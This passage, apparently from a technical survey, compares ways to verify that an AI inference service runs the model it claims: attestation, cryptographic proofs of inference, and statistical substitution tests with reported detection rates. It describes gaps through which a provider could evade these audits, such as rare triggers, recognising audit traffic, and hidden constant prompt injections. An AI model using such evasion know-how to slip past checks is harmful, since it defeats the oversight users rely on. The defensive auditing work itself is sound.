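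Song (*FlashProve-Next*, 2026) objects that attestation only moves trust to the chip maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks. Attestation also ties users to particular hardware, and Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The objection is fair, but a user who worries mainly about a re-uploader or a dishonest host may reasonably trust the chip maker.

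### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference needs no trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash and prevents the provider from changing them later. With each reply y, the provider sends a proof of the statement

y = F(W, x, r)

where F is the model's exact calculation, W the committed weights, x the prompt and r the random seed used for choosing words. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true, which lets a company keep its weights secret.

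Checking a proof takes less work than repeating the calculation because the proof system turns the calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the checker tests an equation at a random point from a set of size N, a false equation passes with a probability of at most d/N. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a set of about 2¹²⁴ numbers for most of these random choices.

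Sable proves that an integer version of an open model produced a given sequence of tokens from a given prompt. The proof covers every generated token, the random choices and the stopping rule. Anyone can recompute the commitment to the weights from the publisher's open weights, and the proof system fixes the operations, so a server that changed the reply through an added branch could not produce a valid proof.

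The chat template and tokeniser run before the calculation that Sable proves, and output filters run after it. A user with trusted copies of the template and tokeniser can still check the input and the output. The user converts the conversation to tokens and compares them with the prompt in the statement, then converts the proved output back to text and compares it with the reply received. A hidden instruction would show up as extra tokens in the prompt.

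Generating proofs takes much less computation than it used to, but still a lot. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. The newer measurements below come from different hardware and different kinds of tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Source | Model | Work proved | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens, on 32 processor threads | 526 seconds |
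| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | Llama-2-7B, using the older system zkLLM | One inference | 388 seconds |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens, on one graphics chip | 92.5 seconds |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens, on one graphics chip | 398 seconds |

Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself. He estimates the cost of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. The proof for that request is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, which suits an auditor better than someone waiting for a chat reply. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a company's secret weights, so the system is meant for open models.

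The provider also has to serve the integer version, because ordinary floating-point results can vary with the hardware and with the other requests in a batch. On a standard text collection, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original model's 86.3 per cent of the time. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 81.8 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a version of Llama 4 Maverick with 400.7 billion parameters, although each token uses only about 16 billion of them. It proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip, and its proofs take up about 19 MB per request. By default, though, each proof checks only one generated token, and a reply the provider cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

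Song's design, FlashProve-Next, includes preprocessing in the proof. Its commitment covers the tokeniser, preprocessing, templates, hidden prompts, and sampling and stopping rules as well as the weights. The system proves only randomly chosen parts of the calculation and works with ordinary floating-point inference. Song reports that a proof with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds of graphics-chip time, so proofs that cover more of the pipeline still require a lot of computation.

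That wider coverage still does not rule out an added step. The first version does not cover external classifiers, which some providers use as output filters. Song also explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has run the full model. At the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without violating the guarantee, and an attacker could change one bank account number by replacing far fewer. If the provider had committed to an altered template from the start, the proof would confirm that the provider used that template.

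### Statistical tests of a service

Without attestation or a proof, a renter can compare the service's answers with those of a reference model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two collections of answers could come from the same distribution. Its dataset contains a million completions from five models. In one version of the test, k(a, b) measures how similar two answers are by comparing them position by position, and the test statistic is

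D² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two answers from the service, b and b′ are two from the reference model, and E is the average over many pairs. If the two models behave identically, answers from different models are on average as similar as answers from the same model, so D² is zero apart from random variation.

*Real Money, Fake Models (2026)* applies the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The answers that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 output differed significantly from the official models' answers on two benchmarks. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

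The formula shows why rare changes are so much harder to find. Suppose the service gives the reference model's answer most of the time and a different kind of answer with probability p. If D₁² is the distance when every answer is different, then

D² = p² × D₁²

If the change affects only one answer in ten, the distance falls to 1 per cent of its original value. At one answer in 10,000, it falls to a hundred-millionth. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses providers that substitute another model on only some requests. Its test ranks the service's answer to each prompt among answers from a local copy of the expected model. Ranks that cluster instead of spreading evenly are a sign of substitution.

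Both tests did poorly in October 2026, when researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies tried them against the varied settings of honest providers. Providers choose their own randomness settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. The researchers therefore set each test's threshold high enough to accept 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. At those thresholds, adapted versions of both tests with 200 requests never detected a service that replaced 10 per cent of its answers.

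The researchers' own method, *API-TAIL* (2026), looks for individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. For each answer, it computes

z = Σ(s − h) / √Σv

where s is how surprising each token is to the claimed model, h is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and v is the variance of that surprise. It first adjusts for the service's overall randomness, then counts the answers with z above 3. The table shows the detection power, which is the chance that the test flags a service replacing a given share of its answers with those of a related model.

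| Claimed model and maximum reply length | 5% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 200 requests | 25% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 30 tokens | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 400 tokens | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9 per cent for each of 26 honest services, and 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents. But detection depends on the substitute. When the older Qwen3.6-27B came from its developer's own platform instead of another provider, the test never detected 10 per cent substitution in the longer replies, even with 400 requests.

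These figures describe a provider that saves money by replacing many answers. If it replaces 10 per cent of them, 200 requests contain about 20 replaced answers for the test to detect. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in 10,000 has only about a 2 per cent chance of appearing in 200 requests, and if it does not appear, any flag the test raises is a false alarm. A provider may also recognise the audit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes this "benchmark evasion" among the attacks it examines. To avoid being recognised, the rank-based test aims to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

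Some constant changes can also escape detection. API-TAIL treats a default system prompt as legitimate and adjusts for its effect on the whole batch. A template that adds the same hidden sentence to every prompt has much the same statistical effect, so the adjustment that protects honest providers could hide that sentence too.
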